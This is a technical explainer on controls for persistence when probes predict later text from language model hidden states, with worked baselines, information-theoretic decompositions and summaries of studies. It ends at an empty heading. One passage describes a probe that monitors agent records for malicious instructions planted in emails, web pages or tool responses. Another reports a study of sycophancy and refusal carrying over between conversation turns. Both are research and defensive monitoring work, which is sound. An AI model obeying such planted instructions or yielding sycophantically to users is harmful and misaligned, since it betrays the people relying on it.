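# Controls for trivial persistence when probes predict later text from language model hidden states

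## Why a probe can predict later text by copying the present

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to find out what information it contains. Many probes look for a property of text the model has already read, such as a word's part of speech. Others use the activity at one point in a text to predict a word, topic or reasoning step that comes later. These probes can succeed by detecting only what is present now, because text often stays the same, or nearly the same, from one position to the next. This tendency is called persistence. For example, a paragraph about football usually follows another paragraph about football, so a probe that detects only the current topic will often predict the next one correctly. Researchers use several controls to separate success due to persistence from success that would show the model had in some sense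 prepared the later text.

### Hidden states, probes and horizons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes a new vector from it, partly using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, written h_t for position t. In a model that generates text from left to right, h_t depends only on the tokens up to position t, so any information it contains about position t + 10 comes from those tokens and from what the model learned in training.

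Most probes are linear. In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. This gives one score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b on many pairs of a hidden state and a correct answer, while the language model itself stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on pairs that were not used in training.

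The label y_t is the correct answer at position t. It can be a token, the topic of a sentence or the state of a task the model is working through. A forecasting probe receives the hidden state h_t and must predict y_{t+k}, where the horizon k is the number of tokens or sentences between the hidden state and the label. Some studies use horizons of a few tokens. For example, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) predicted upcoming tokens from single hidden states of GPT-J-6B. Accuracy at predicting tokens falls quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained separate linear probes for each layer and horizon on general text and compared them with a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is. The probes' accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at k = 8 its confidence band overlapped the baseline at every layer of all three models.

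Broader labels persist over longer stretches of text. *ParaScopes* (2025) decoded hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at paragraph breaks, and its linear method could often recover the topic or subject domain of the next paragraph. Consecutive paragraphs tend to share a subject domain, though.

### Three topics and an 80% score

A made-up example shows how well copying the current topic can predict a later one. Every sentence in a collection of texts has one of three topics, A, B or C. From one sentence to the next, the topic stays the same with probability 0.80, moves forward (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.15, and moves backward (A to C, C to B, B to A) with probability 0.05.

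| Current topic | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

A text is equally likely to start on any of the three topics. Because each column of the table also adds up to 1, each topic still has a probability of one third at every later sentence. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of a sentence and predicts the topic of the next sentence, so the horizon is one sentence.

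Guessing at random among the three topics is right 33% of the time. A rule that uses only the current topic and always predicts that it will continue is right 80% of the time, because the topic stays the same with probability 0.80 whether it is A, B or C.

A probe will learn this rule from training. Suppose the hidden state contains the current topic in a form that a linear probe can use, and no other relevant information. Among the training pairs whose current topic is A, the later topic is A in about 80 cases out of 100, B in 15 and C in 5. The weights that minimise the usual training loss make the probe output those same proportions, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, for every hidden state with topic A. The probe therefore always gives the current topic the highest probability. A researcher who reports 80% accuracy against a chance level of 33% has only confirmed that the hidden state contains the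 current topic.

*PRISM* (2026) presents tables like this one for real model output. It used the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to sort the steps of written-out reasoning into four categories: setup and retrieval, analysis and computation, uncertainty and verification, and final answer. Each transition probability is the number of times one category followed another, divided by the number of times the earlier category occurred.

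### Five explanations of a successful forecast

Copying the present is only one way a probe can predict later text correctly. We distinguish five explanations, though all of them may contribute to a single probe's accuracy.

The label may persist, as topics do in the example. Topics and stages of reasoning last for a while, so a probe for them can score well by predicting the present one. Copying works poorly for tokens, which seldom repeat at the next position ("the" rarely follows "the"). Hidden states also persist. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) reports correlations between them that decay slowly with distance, especially in deep layers.

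Even when the label changes, the current label can help predict the next one. "San" makes "Francisco" likely, and in the three-topic texts a forward move is three times as common as a backward one. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found similar regularities in reasoning. It grouped the steps of reasoning chains into clusters and estimated the probability of each transition. The transitions were markedly asymmetric, with some clusters appearing mostly at the start of chains and others, such as synthesis, tending to end them. A probe that has learned such probabilities can predict changes that a probe copying the current label would miss, while still using only the information in that label.

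Properties of the whole document that change slowly, if at all, can also affect both the current label and the later one. Language is the clearest example. In a mixed collection of English and French documents, a probe that detects French in h_t will favour French tokens twenty positions later, and will easily beat a predictor based only on each token's frequency in the collection. The current and later tokens are both French because the document is in French, not because one caused the other. Genre, author and formatting have the same effect.

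This slowness also causes trouble when a researcher splits data into training and test sets. If positions from the same text are assigned to the two sets at random, most test positions have near neighbours in the training set, and the probe can rely on their similarity. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports an example using sequences from slowly changing random processes. Its probes estimate the "belief state", the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden condition of the process. With a random split, the probes reached a median R² (the share of variation they account for, 1 being perfect) of 0.986. Training on an early stretch of the sequence and testing on the rest gave 0.970, and testing on a different sequence gave 0.976. The drop was small, though larger for one type of process than for the others, and its size in one data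 set does not show how large it will be in another.

Position in the text can also predict the label. Recipes list ingredients before steps, and scientific papers put conclusions near the end. If a hidden state reveals how far along the text is, a probe can learn which labels are common at that point and ignore everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, checked for this. They inserted each hidden state from step-by-step reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. The label was whether the second run gave the correct answer. This label is an experimental outcome rather than later text, but a probe could still predict it from position, because states from early positions lead to correct answers more often than states from late ones.

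On LLaMA 3.1 8B, their probe reached an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 means no skill.) The researchers trained two more probes to measure how much position contributed. One learned arbitrary labels that depended only on position and reached 0.615, so the hidden states do contain some information about position. The other trained on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position so that it could learn only the success rate at each position, and reached 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the original score. The result could be very different for a label tied more closely to the layout of a text.

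The remaining explanation, and the one that makes these experiments worth doing, is anticipation, in which the hidden state contains information about the later label beyond what the current label gives. For example, the hidden state at the end of a line of verse might already encode the word that will end the next line. In the three-topic texts, the hidden state at the end of a sentence on topic A might differ depending on whether the next sentence stays on A or moves to B.

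A model can anticipate later text in this sense without anything like a plan. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why later tokens are predictable from hidden states. In pre-caching, the model prepares for later tokens at the expense of its current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current token also serve later ones. Either could leave information about the later label in h_t, and a probe's score doesn't show which one did.

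### Dividing the information

Information theory gives an exact way to separate what the current label contributes to a prediction from what everything else contributes. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(x; y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent and, unlike a correlation coefficient, captures relationships of any form. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

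In the three-topic texts, the next sentence is equally likely to be about any of the three topics if the current topic is unknown, so the uncertainty is log2 3 = 1.58 bits. Knowing the current topic changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. The mutual information between the current and next topics is the difference, 0.70 bits.

For a forecast from a hidden state, the division is

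I(h_t; y_{t+k}) = I(y_t; y_{t+k}) + I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t).

The left side is all the information that the hidden state holds about the later label. The term I(y_t; y_{t+k}) is the part that the current label provides by itself. The last term, I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t), is what the hidden state adds when the current label is already known (the vertical bar means "given"). In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved the same relation for any function of a model's representation. Here the function returns the current label. In their experiments it returned the word without its context, so that they could measure how much the context added.

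By the chain rule of information theory, the hidden state h_t and the current label y_t together always contain I(y_t; y_{t+k}) + I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t) of information about the later label y_{t+k}. If h_t fully determines y_t, adding the label to the hidden state adds no information, so this sum equals I(h_t; y_{t+k}), the information in the hidden state alone.

The equation thus assumes that y_t can be read exactly from h_t. Otherwise, the right-hand side is too large by the amount of information about the later label that y_t has and h_t lacks. In the extreme case where the hidden state is pure noise, it would hold 0 bits about the next topic, but I(y_t; y_{t+1}) would still be 0.70 bits. Less extreme failures are easy to produce by accident. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence may not determine the sentence's topic, because the decisive word has yet to come. The probe in the example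 therefore reads the end of the sentence.

In principle the condition is mild. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model never gives exactly the same vector to two different contexts. If so, h_t determines the text up to position t and every label that depends only on that text. But h_t then also holds exactly as much information about the later label as the text so far does, so the equation would describe only how predictable the text is, regardless of the model.

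Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore argue for counting only usable information, which is the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. They compare a document with its encrypted version. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the unencrypted one. For usable information, it is not enough that some function computes y_t from h_t; the chosen probes must be able to compute it. If a linear map recovers the current label exactly from h_t, the division still holds for linear probes. If not, subtracting the score of the current label from the score of the hidden state can mislead badly. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word alone does not determine it. This representation scores lower than the word alone, although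 it contains exactly the information the word lacks.

Conditioning on the current label y_t separates the five explanations, though imperfectly. Persistence of the label and likely successors both fall under I(y_t; y_{t+k}), which is available without any anticipation. Anticipation falls under I(h_t; y_{t+k} | y_t), which the controls try to isolate. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated the mutual information between compressed summaries of the text so far and of a later hidden state. Because this total is not divided into such parts, a high value may come from persistence, anticipation or a mixture.

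Slowly changing document properties and position in the document can contribute to either term. For example, the token "table" is a word in both English and French, so it doesn't identify the document's language. The hidden state probably does, because it draws on earlier tokens. It therefore holds information about the next tokens beyond the current label, but that information may be only that the document is in French. Similarly, if every three-topic text had to end on topic C, a hidden state that indicated the end was near would improve a forecast based on the current topic alone. Earlier labels can have the same effect when the next label depends on more than the current one. *PRISM* allows for this by estimating transitions from several preceding categories at once. All of these cases meet the definition of anticipation, but most people who ask whether a model anticipates its text mean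 something more specific.

In the example so far, position and document make no difference, and I(h_t; y_{t+1} | y_t) lies between 0 and 0.88 bits. At 0, the hidden state adds nothing to the current topic, and no probe can beat 80% accuracy except by luck. At 0.88, the hidden state fully determines the next topic, and a good enough probe is always right. Between these limits, the hidden state can add information without raising the best possible accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of hidden state, one followed by the same topic 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time, with forward moves still three times as common as backward ones. The hidden state then adds about 0.05 bits of information about the next topic, but the best forecast is still to repeat the current topic, which is right 80% of the time.

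## How long hidden states stay similar across a text

Measuring persistence does not require a probe. Researchers can compare the hidden states at two positions in the same text directly, and Cagnetta and Acevedo do so with an autocorrelation function. From each hidden state they subtract the average state at that position across many texts, then rescale the results so that their average squared length is 1. For layer ℓ and two positions k tokens apart, the autocorrelation is

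c_ℓ(k) = E[h_{t−k} · h_t].

Here E is the average over texts, and the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. c_ℓ(k) is 1 at k = 0 and close to 0 when two states from the same text are no more alike than two states from different texts. The sum of c_ℓ(k) over all distances k is the integrated autocorrelation, which summarizes a layer's persistence in a single number.

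The same formula works for labels encoded as one-hot vectors. It then gives the probability that two labels match, minus the chance rate, rescaled so that a certain match is 1. For instance, the topics in the three-topic texts have an autocorrelation of 0.70 at a distance of one sentence, 0.48 at two and 0.14 at five.

### An artificial language with known structure

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which concepts a hidden state should contain or how long each should last. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore began with an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. The generator replaces it with two symbols, picked at random from eight pairs that fixed rules allow, then replaces each new symbol in the same way until there are 32 tokens. Symbols near the top of this tree govern longer stretches of the sentence than symbols near the bottom,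 much as a topic covers more text than a phrase.

The researchers trained a five-layer transformer on this language until its predictions were almost as good as the rules allow. Because they knew every symbol in every tree, they could check what each layer encoded. Layer 1 encoded both single tokens and completed pairs. Layer 2 added symbols that govern four tokens, and layer 3 added symbols that govern eight and kept them for several tokens afterwards.

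The autocorrelation had the same structure. In layer 1 it rose above the noise only at distances of one and two tokens. In layer 3 it fell in steps, by a factor of 8.5 between distances 3 and 4 and 24 between distances 7 and 8. Counting back from the last token the model read, a four-token symbol had just become complete at distance 3, and an eight-token symbol at distance 7. One token further back, the symbol was still incomplete, so it could not be encoded as a finished symbol. In layers 3 and 4, symbols encoded at both positions accounted for 52% to 67% of the autocorrelation at distances 1 to 3, and for 86% to 95% at distances 4 to 7.

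However, the growth with depth stopped at layer 3. Layer 4 had the same steps, but its values were two to four times lower, and layer 5's highest value was a tenth of layer 3's at the same distance. Layer 5 had dropped most of the long-lasting symbols and mainly encoded what would come next. Near the end of the sentence, the symbol for the coming pair of tokens explained 51% of layer 5's variance, while the symbol for the pair just completed explained 8%. In this model, the layer with the strongest predictions had little persistence. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

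In checkpoints from that run, the autocorrelation before training was positive and equally high at every distance, reaching about 0.07 in layer 4. An untrained transformer gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so the hidden states at two positions are similar because they average mostly the same tokens. Training removed this similarity and then produced the steps one at a time, starting with the shortest distances. Each step appeared one stage after the model's error had fallen far enough to show that the model had learned the symbol responsible for it.

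### Real text

Cagnetta and Acevedo repeated the measurement on English text with five language models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation faded within a few tokens. At any distance, it was higher in deeper layers, and in the deepest layers its curve flattened into a tail spanning the whole context.

The tail is constant, although it looks like a very slow decay. Let m be the average hidden state of one text. Shuffling the text's positions makes the expected dot product of two states almost exactly the squared length of m, whatever the distance between them. The shuffled curves in Gemma 2 2B were flat, and subtracting m removed the tail. Much of the long-range similarity therefore comes from something all positions in a text share, such as its language, genre or overall subject. With m subtracted, the integrated autocorrelation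 grew only through the first half of each network and then roughly levelled off.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out which concepts persist. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features are active only when the text has some recognisable property, such as legal language or a plural noun, so researchers use them as stand-ins for concepts.

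Cagnetta and Acevedo counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active, using the 1,000 most frequently active features in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. When the tokens of each text were shuffled, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so more frequent activation of deep features doesn't explain the increase. Most features stay active for a token or two, and a minority stay active for tens of tokens.

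Layers with longer-lasting features also had higher autocorrelation. The correlation between mean feature duration and integrated autocorrelation ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 across models and text collections. After the researchers subtracted each text's average state, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.96 and rose in every model except Gemma 2 9B. Two quantities that both grow with depth will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the researchers also intervened. They removed one long-lasting feature from the hidden states at every token but the last in a stretch where it was active, then measured how much less similar those states became to the last token's state.

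Removing the long-lasting features lowered the similarity by 3% to 13%. Removing every active feature lowered it by 44% to 68%, while removing a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not last lowered it by less than 1%. The comparison with short-lived features is not quite fair, because they are also smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, the long-lasting features accounted for about four times as much of the hidden state's squared length as the short-lived ones.

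### Building persistence into the autoencoder

A standard sparse autoencoder processes each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues proved in *Priors in Time* (2026) that this amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the number of active features has the same distribution throughout a text. Hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit neither assumption. They varied in more independent directions later in the text, and the similarity between neighbouring states depended on their position.

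They also found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 hidden states could reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This is less impressive than a forecast with the same score, because the method uses the current state to choose the weights. Even a weighted sum of 500 random vectors would reproduce about 22% of the variance of a vector with 2,304 entries, the size of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states.

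Their alternative autoencoder splits each state into a part that the context can supply and a new part. On web text, the context part made up about 80% of the length of the reconstructed state but explained only 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 66%. A component that hardly changes from one token to the next, as persistence would produce, can be long and still explain little variance.

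In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training. They reserved a fifth of the features for high-level content and added a training term that rewards those features for having similar values at adjacent tokens of the same text and different values in different texts. These features changed more smoothly than those of a standard design, but that is weak evidence on its own because the training rewards smoothness directly. It is more informative that they grouped exam questions by subject, although the training used no subject labels, while the unconstrained features grouped tokens by part of speech. When the researchers joined unrelated passages, some high-level features stayed active after the subject changed, so the hidden state can persist when the label has already changed.

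Both designs fix in advance which part of the autoencoder handles persistent information. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead use a learned timescale for each feature. They first showed that after a feature of a standard autoencoder became active, later hidden states stayed aligned with its direction for longer in natural documents than in texts spliced together from sentences of different documents. Since the spliced texts keep each sentence intact, the difference must come from continuity across sentences.

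In their design, each feature has a running value s_t, which it updates at every token:

s_t = λ s_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t.

Here a_t is the feature's activation at the current token, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training sets for each feature. An activation loses half its influence after about 7 tokens if λ is 0.9, and after about 69 if λ is 0.99. Most features ended up with short timescales and a few with long ones. The slowest features tracked the subject of the text. A linear probe using only these features predicted the current subject of spliced exam questions nearly as well as a probe using features that the researchers had picked using subject labels.

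Luo and colleagues also tested how long such information lasts. They used records of AI agents in which an email, web page or tool response sometimes contained a malicious instruction. They ran each record through a separate model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained a probe to detect the instruction from that model's representations at the end of the suspicious passage. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with fast features or standard autoencoders but stayed higher with slow features. Some of that retention comes from the autoencoder, because its running values carry old activations forward whether or not the language model's later hidden states still reflect them.

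### When persistence is the finding

In this last experiment, persistence is the desired result, because a monitor is useful if it can still detect a malicious instruction 350 tokens later. But accuracy at that distance would not be evidence that the earlier hidden state anticipated anything, because whether the text contained an instruction was already settled.

Persistence is therefore an artefact only when the claim is about change or anticipation. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the subject of the next paragraph from the hidden states of the current one. This is evidence that hidden states carry a stable representation of subject, but not that the model has prepared its next paragraph.

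Claims about persistence need controls too. The subject of a football article stays readable in its later hidden states partly because the article keeps mentioning football, so the model may be detecting the subject anew at each mention. Evidence that it retains the subject has to come from text where the cue no longer appears. Luo and colleagues partly addressed this by using only failed attacks, in which the agent never completed the action the attacker wanted and so could not reveal the instruction that way. Even then, a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so a signal that is still readable after 350 tokens may have been retrieved again rather than kept in every state in between.

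### Behaviour from turn to turn

Model behaviour also persists over a conversation. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour in one turn makes it more likely in the next. They studied hallucination (giving a false answer), refusal, and sycophancy, in which the model is swayed by a user's stated confidence or self-doubt. For each of three open models and six data sets, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, choosing consecutive questions that were similar in meaning. They used simple text matching to judge whether each answer showed the behaviour.

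They modelled the results as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state one turn earlier. They measured persistence as the sum of two probabilities, that a present behaviour continues and that an absent one stays absent. This sum, the trace of the transition matrix, equals 1 if the previous turn has no effect on the current one. Subtracting 1 gives the autocorrelation from one turn to the next.

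The correction for base rates matters. When a user confidently stated a wrong answer, only 13% of turns were sycophantic, so about 87% of non-sycophantic turns would precede another non-sycophantic turn even without any persistence. The observed figure was 89%, and the trace was only 1.14.

| Behaviour and data set | Similar questions in sequence | Questions in random order | Same question after different turns (Llama only) |
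|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but sure | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The trace averaged 1.31 when similar questions were asked in sequence, and was highest for refusal, compared with an average of 1.06 when questions were in random order. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a behaviour carries over mainly when the conversation stays on one topic. But much of the difference may arise simply because similar questions tend to receive similar answers. A model with no memory of earlier turns would still refuse several dangerous requests in a row.

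To check this, the researchers compared answers to the same question after different preceding turns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the table's last column). Every sum stayed above 1, which suggests that the preceding turns have some effect of their own. For refusal, however, the sums were much closer to 1 than in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because it covers one model and only questions that drew both kinds of answer.

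The study also links behaviour to hidden states. At the first token of each answer, the researchers measured the angle between the average hidden state with the behaviour and the average without it. Across models and data sets, larger angles went with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78), and the researchers describe the model as geometrically trapped in its current behaviour. Their own control weakens this reading, because when the questions were in random order, most of the persistence disappeared but the angles stayed about the same. A large angle shows that the hidden states distinguish the two behaviours clearly, which helps a probe, but it doesn't by itself make the behaviour last.

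### Choosing a layer, horizon and unit

In real models, a probe on a deep layer usually has more persistence to exploit than a probe on a shallow one. Better forecasts at deeper layers may therefore reflect better copying, so each layer needs its own comparison. Low autocorrelation doesn't rule out copying, because the measure averages over the whole vector and a probe can rely on a small part of it. In the artificial language, one symbol was perfectly readable from layer 3 while accounting for less than about 10% of the variance. A label stored in a low-variance direction like this could persist with little effect on the average.

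A longer horizon removes only some of the persistence, because the part shared by the whole text does not fade with distance. Subtracting each text's average hidden state removes the shared part, but that average includes states after the position the probe reads, which would leak information about the future in a forecasting experiment. The average should therefore cover only earlier positions. Distance in tokens can also poorly reflect how much has changed. In the artificial language, similarity dropped sharply at the boundaries of the tree, and in ordinary text, two tokens five positions apart may be in the same sentence or in different paragraphs.

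The choice of unit affects both which hidden states the probe reads and how accurate copying is. Luo and colleagues found that slow features become active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, so a probe that reads the end of each sentence may sample positions where information about the broader context is especially prominent. Copying is also more accurate with smaller units. If a topic lasts ten sentences of twenty tokens each, it changes at one sentence boundary in ten but at only one token in 200. Copying the current topic is then right 90% of the time one sentence ahead and 99.5% of the time one token ahead.

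## Baselines that know only the present

Because the accuracy of copying depends so much on the unit, no score by itself proves that a probe does more than copy. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a baseline, a simpler predictor that uses less information on the same test pairs. Beating a baseline rules out more explanations for the probe's success when that baseline uses more of the present. The table lists the baselines from weakest to strongest.

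| Baseline | What it uses | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | How common each label is | Correct guesses of common labels |
| Copy | The current label or hidden state | Persistence |
| Current label | The current label and which labels tend to follow it | Persistence and likely successors |
| Current token | The current token and word-pair statistics | The same for tokens; for other labels, whatever one word reveals |
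| Text only | All the text up to position t | All of the above, plus document properties and position, as far as the predictor can detect them |

### Scoring a probe against a baseline

The usual way to express a probe's lead is a skill score:

skill = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

Skill is the number of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids, minus any new errors it makes, as a share of the baseline's errors. A perfect probe has a skill of 1, a probe that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse probe has a negative skill. In the three-topic texts, a probe with 80% accuracy has a skill of 0.70 relative to label frequency, which is right 33% of the time, but 0 relative to copying, which is also right 80% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would have a skill of 0.78 relative to label frequency and 0.25 relative to copying.

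The skill score becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If copying is right for 99.5% of 10,000 test tokens, it makes 50 errors. A probe that makes 40 errors has a skill of 0.20, but the difference is only ten tokens, which may all come from one or two documents.

For forecasts of numbers or whole hidden states, the equivalent is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the baseline's. If the baseline always predicts the average, this is the familiar R². A probe can have a high R² and still do worse than copying the current state. Suppose the hidden states are scaled as they were for the autocorrelation, so that predicting the average state gives a mean squared error of 1. Copying then gives an error of 2 − 2c, where c is the autocorrelation at the chosen distance. If c is 0.95, copying has an error of 0.10. A probe with an error of 0.12 has an R² of 0.88, but its skill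 relative to copying is −0.20.

When c is below 0.5, repeating the current state gives a larger squared error than predicting the average. Multiplying the current state by c lowers the error to 1 − c², which never exceeds 1, the error of predicting the average. This scaled copy is therefore the better baseline for squared error. The topics in the example have an autocorrelation of 0.48 at two sentences, where plain copying has a squared error of 1.035, slightly worse than the average, even though its topic is correct 65.5% of the time. The scaled copy has an error of 0.77.

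### Label frequency and copying

The label-frequency baseline always predicts the most common label. For a numerical label, it predicts a constant, the mean if the score is squared error and the median if it is absolute error. It corrects for unbalanced data but rules out none of the five explanations, because it uses nothing about the particular text.

The copy baseline controls for persistence by predicting that the later label will be the same as the current one. It needs no training, but it needs a current label for every test pair. If an automatic classifier assigns the labels and makes some errors, copying will look less accurate than it is, because a wrong current label often differs from a correct later one. These errors inflate the probe's lead over the baseline.

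For hidden states, the copy baseline predicts that the vector will not change. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) calls this the identity baseline, and its results show how much the baseline can change the interpretation of a forecast's accuracy. Kayal and Dashti forecast across successive layers at a fixed point in the text, not across successive positions. For each of 57 exam subjects, they fitted a single linear map that predicts a hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B at the next layer from the state at the current layer. In the middle layers, the map explained about 99% of the variance.

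That figure comes from a formula, one minus the squared relative error, that in effect compares the map with a prediction of zero. The identity baseline, which predicts no change, is much harder to beat. On five subjects, the baseline's average error was 0.245 of the length of the true vector, and the linear map's was 0.190, about 22% lower. By the same variance formula, the baseline's error would correspond to 94%.

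Copying works well between layers because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, which leaves much of the vector unchanged. A token's vector is not formed by adding an update to the previous token's vector, so the 0.245 figure does not apply to forecasts of later text.

### What the *ParaScopes* baselines leave out

*ParaScopes* tried to decode the next paragraph, a target for which copying should work well, but its main comparison has no copy baseline. It tested two ways of turning the hidden states at a paragraph break into text. One maps them linearly to a vector that a separate text model, SONAR, decodes into a passage. The other inserts them into a second run of Llama 3.2 3B with an otherwise blank context and lets the model continue. The researchers scored each result by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the paragraph the model had originally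 written (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction).

| Method or baseline | Input | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | Blank context | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | Hidden states at the break | 0.43 |
| Revealed tokens | First five tokens of the next paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | Hidden states at the break | 0.55 |
| Regeneration | All the preceding text | 0.82 |
| SONAR copy | The next paragraph itself | 0.94 |

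The blind baseline is equivalent to label frequency, because it reflects only what the model tends to write with no context. The revealed-token baseline provides a scale for the scores but doesn't control for persistence, because it includes part of the next paragraph, which the decoders lack, and none of the earlier text, which the hidden states draw on. The paper concludes that the hidden states hold information equivalent to about five tokens of future text, but this doesn't mean that the model has prepared five tokens.

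Regeneration gives a realistic upper limit because the model generates text partly at random and doesn't write the same paragraph twice, even with all the preceding text. The linear map scores 56% of the way from the blind baseline to regeneration, and the transplanted states score 37% of the way.

A copy baseline would use the preceding paragraph as its guess for the next one. In a text on one subject, this guess would usually have the right subject and the wrong details. The linear map's results show a similar pattern. A language model judged that 76% of the map's paragraphs were at least in a related subject area, against 4% for the blind baseline and 51% for ten revealed tokens. Only 3% matched the original in moderate detail, against 17% for five revealed tokens. Copying less easily explains the results from the transplanted states, which matched the subject area in only 43% of cases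 but reached moderate detail in 15%.

A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 9B rules out copying more directly. The researchers had the model write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted the state at the break between them. Over 20 pairs, the resulting text had an average similarity of 0.48 to the second paragraph, which copying the first topic could not produce. However, the instructions had already named the second topic, so the state may have contained what the model had read.

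### Learned successors and log loss

The current-label baseline controls for likely changes from one label to another as well as for persistence. Researchers build it by counting how often each label follows every label, including itself, in the training data at the same horizon as the probe. Its forecast is the set of resulting probabilities for the current label, such as 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 after topic A.

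In the three-topic texts, a predictor that has learned the transition table and one that only copies the current topic give the same answers up to eight sentences ahead, so accuracy cannot distinguish them over that range. Both are right 80% of the time one sentence ahead. At nine sentences, a forward move becomes the most likely outcome, but the learned baseline is right 34.9% of the time and copying 34.6%.

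Log loss does separate them, because it scores the probabilities instead of the top answer. It is the average of −log2 p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the label that actually occurred, and lower is better. Consider a copier that gives the current topic 0.80 and splits the rest evenly, 0.10 for each other topic. Its log loss is

−0.80 log2 0.80 − 0.20 log2 0.10 = 0.922 bits.

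The true transition rule gives

−0.80 log2 0.80 − 0.15 log2 0.15 − 0.05 log2 0.05 = 0.884 bits.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequency | 33% | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| Copy, certain that the topic stays | 80% | infinite | 0.400 |
| Copy, 0.10 for each other topic | 80% | 0.922 | 0.340 |
| True transition rule | 80% | 0.884 | 0.335 |

The squared error here is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the topic that occurred, 0 for the others). On this measure too, the rule does slightly better than the copier. A copier that is completely certain has infinite log loss because it gave zero probability to every change that occurred, so almost any probe would look good by comparison.

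The difference of 0.038 bits between the copier and the true rule is small, but the effect a researcher is looking for may also be small. An earlier version of the example had two kinds of hidden state, one followed by the same topic 90% of the time and the other 70%. A probe that distinguishes them has a log loss of 0.837 bits. That is 0.047 bits better than the true rule, and all of this gain is anticipation. The probe's gain over the copier is 0.085 bits, but almost half of that comes from forward moves being more common than backward ones.

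Log loss also has a weakness, because it penalises a probe for misplaced confidence as well as for missing information. A probe that always gives the current topic 0.90, the forward topic 0.075 and the backward topic 0.025 has a log loss of 0.948 bits. This is worse than the copier's score, even though the probe has learned that forward moves are three times as common as backward ones and the copier has not. Researchers can adjust a probe's confidence on held-out data before comparing it with the baseline, and should adjust the baseline in the same way.

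The current-label baseline leaves out earlier labels, document properties and position. The researcher can add some of these to the table by counting transitions separately for English and French documents, or for the beginning and end of a text. But each addition divides the data into smaller groups, and a baseline with too little data in each group will be weak and make the probe look better than it is. Testing only on pairs whose label changes removes any credit for copying the current label, but a probe can still gain credit by predicting the most likely new label.

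### Word pairs and *Future Lens*

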